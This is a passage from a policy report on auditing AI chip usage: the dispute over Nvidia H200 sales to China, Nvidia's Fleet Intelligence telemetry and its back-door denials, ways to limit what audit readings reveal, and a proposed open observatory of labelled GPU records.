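The US government agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell the faster H200 to approved Chinese customers. Tu Xinquan, a trade scholar in Beijing, welcomed the decision but told China Daily that the security concerns had some basis. By mid-2026 the United States had approved ten Chinese buyers, but Nvidia had not delivered any H200s to them, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*.

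Security probably wasn't China's only motive. Kumar, in *Nvidia's H20 chips under fire in China*, links the August notices to a push for local chips as well as to back-door risks. The Decoder's *China reportedly tightens Nvidia H200 restrictions* relays a report that officials considered making H200 buyers purchase a set share of Chinese chips too. That requirement would support Chinese chip makers but wouldn't address a back door in the H200. The especially strong warnings about government work fit a security concern better.

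Whichever motive was stronger, a Chinese operator is very unlikely to send its readings for an audit to a server that Nvidia runs.

### Nvidia's answer

Nvidia told the Associated Press, whose report Tang co-wrote, that its chips have no back doors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. Reber gave a fuller reply in August 2025 in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, on Nvidia's blog. He argues that a remote off switch in a chip would be a permanent flaw that hackers could exploit, and compares it to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake after selling the car.

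His historical example is the Clipper Chip, which the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. It encrypted communications but let the government decrypt them. Researchers soon found flaws that could let others tamper with the system, and the government's access made users trust the chip less.

Reber does not object to monitoring software. He writes that "optional software features, controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors". Fleet Intelligence was meant to be this kind of optional feature. The customer installs it, the agent is read-only, and its source code is public. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* concludes that Nvidia couldn't use the service to switch off smuggled chips, but could probably use the data to work out how they were smuggled.

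This answers some of the objections well. A customer that has inspected the version it runs doesn't have to take Nvidia's word that the agent won't shut anything down.

However, open-source software can't show what is in the hardware. The H100's firmware is closed to outside inspection, so China's regulator couldn't rule out a back door by reading the agent's code. Nvidia's statement that its GPUs contain no "hardware tracking technology" can also be true while its software reveals where the GPUs are. The code shows what data leaves the customer's building, but not who reads it after it reaches Nvidia.

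Nvidia is also making Fleet Intelligence, previously optional, compulsory for neoclouds outside the United States. In announcing the requirement, Nvidia described the tool as a way for customers to verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the US Bureau of Industry and Security. It also introduced a team with government experience to deal with the intelligence and national security community. Even if that team never sees a customer's readings, a buyer in Malaysia now has good reason to ask who does. The agent still can't switch off a chip, but the buyer no longer has the free choice that Reber's argument relied on.

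Supporters of the Chip Security Act say it wouldn't create the kind of control that Nvidia opposes. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* says the bill forbids kill switches, but the clause it quotes only bars anyone from reading the bill as requiring one. Still, neither location checks nor usage reports need a kill switch. Offline licensing, in which a chip stops working without a valid licence, comes much closer to what Reber fears.

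### Ways to reveal less

An audit can use true readings without sending all of them to Nvidia or a foreign government. Four remedies seem practical, though each makes some part of the auditor's job harder.

The simplest way to limit what telemetry reveals is to send only summaries. If the operator's 12,000 running chips each report nine counters every second, they produce about 9.3 billion numbers a day. A monthly report could instead give the total computing used by each training job and one total for everything else. The auditor could compare those totals with a legal threshold without seeing the daily pattern of customer demand.

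With only summaries, the auditor could no longer run the classifier or look for contradictory readings. The operator could partly fix this by keeping the detailed readings and sending hashes of them with each summary, as Cankaya and colleagues propose for network traffic. The auditor would later ask to see a few randomly chosen hours and check them against the hashes. This would stop the operator from rewriting the readings later, but it wouldn't prove that they were true when recorded.

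The operator would also have to keep the readings long enough. Fleet Intelligence keeps them for 365 days by default, according to NVIDIA's *Settings*, but the customer can choose another period, so an audit rule would need to set a minimum.

Software could also classify the chips' work on site. NVIDIA says its Fleet Intelligence agent has an offline mode that saves readings in local files. A classifier could read those files there and report only that 3,000 chips were training.

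Even if all 12,000 chips were serving customers, a classifier like Rahman and Tajdari's could wrongly flag hundreds of them in each 30-second window. To explain these false alarms, the operator might have to show the auditor the readings it wanted to keep private. An inspector could instead look at the flagged records on site and take away only a conclusion.

Local classification also risks revealing how the auditor's classifier works. An operator that can study the classifier on site may learn how to fool it, as the designers of the most successful disguise in Rahman and Tajdari's experiment did. The auditor would therefore need a protected computer on site, running verified software.

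Delaying the reports would protect plans that soon become public anyway, such as the launch of a new model. A 30-day delay would be tolerable for a run of 10^26 FLOP, which would take all 20,000 of the operator's chips about 145 days. It would be far too long for the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, which the same chips would pass in about two weeks and could pass twice before the first readings arrived. Sending hashes of the readings immediately would at least prevent the operator from changing them during the delay.

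Finally, a neutral body could receive the readings instead of Nvidia or a rival government. It could adapt the open-source agent to send them to its own server. This would address China's objection to Nvidia's server, but not its suspicions about Nvidia's chips. The body would also hold the secrets of many competing companies in one place, so Reber's warning about single points of failure in chips would apply to its database too. Governments would also have to agree on who ran it.

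| Remedy | What it protects | What outsiders still learn | Main cost to the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send summaries | Daily demand and details of individual servers | The size and rough timing of training | Less evidence with which to check the totals |
| Classify on site | Nearly all the detailed readings | How many chips appear to be training | False alarms are harder to explain, and the operator may study the classifier |
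| Delay reports | Current plans | Everything in the reports, but later | The auditor may discover a violation too late |
| Use a neutral body | Readings from rivals and the chip maker | The body sees whatever the operator sends | Governments must agree on the body and keep its data safe |

A company under a national law could probably combine the first two, with random checks of the stored readings. Rival governments would also need the neutral body, because neither would want the other, or the other's chip maker, to hold its data.

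### A proposal for an open observatory

Some operators, such as publicly funded computing centres, have much less to hide. In 2026 a researcher who works on tools for telling training from inference proposed an Open Compute Verification Observatory, in which these centres would publish their chips' readings. Each record would include a label for what the chips were actually doing, so anyone could use it to test a classifier. The centres could start with ordinary counters and later add electromagnetic measurements, network taps and attestation.

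The proposed starting point is Switzerland, where the Alps supercomputer has more than 10,000 of Nvidia's GH200 chips. A Swiss project used it to build Apertus, a language model whose weights and training data are public. A project like this has enough chips to produce useful records, unlike an independent researcher, and would be willing to label them for outsiders, which a frontier company probably wouldn't do. Confidentiality should also be less of a problem because the project has already published its model.

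The author took the idea from satellite navigation. When Europe's Galileo system failed for about a week in 2019, outsiders could not independently see what its satellites were doing. Within about two months, volunteers had built a public network of receivers to monitor them. The author acknowledges that the comparison has limits. Galileo broadcasts its signals to everyone, while a data centre has to choose to publish its readings. Also, nobody was faking Galileo's signals to fool the volunteers.

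The author also raises a more serious objection: the centres that volunteer would be the ones nobody is worried about. A voluntary scheme might even do harm if a company could join it for show and then argue that stricter checks were unnecessary. The author replies that the observatory would be there to give researchers a shared record of what real clusters look like, on which they could develop and compare methods, rather than to catch anyone.

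That seems worth having even if no frontier company ever joins. Rahman and Tajdari's experiment used at most eight chips at a time, and the Alps supercomputer could provide labelled records from training runs on thousands. It would probably help less with false alarms from busy chatbot services, since a public research centre is unlikely to have millions of customers.
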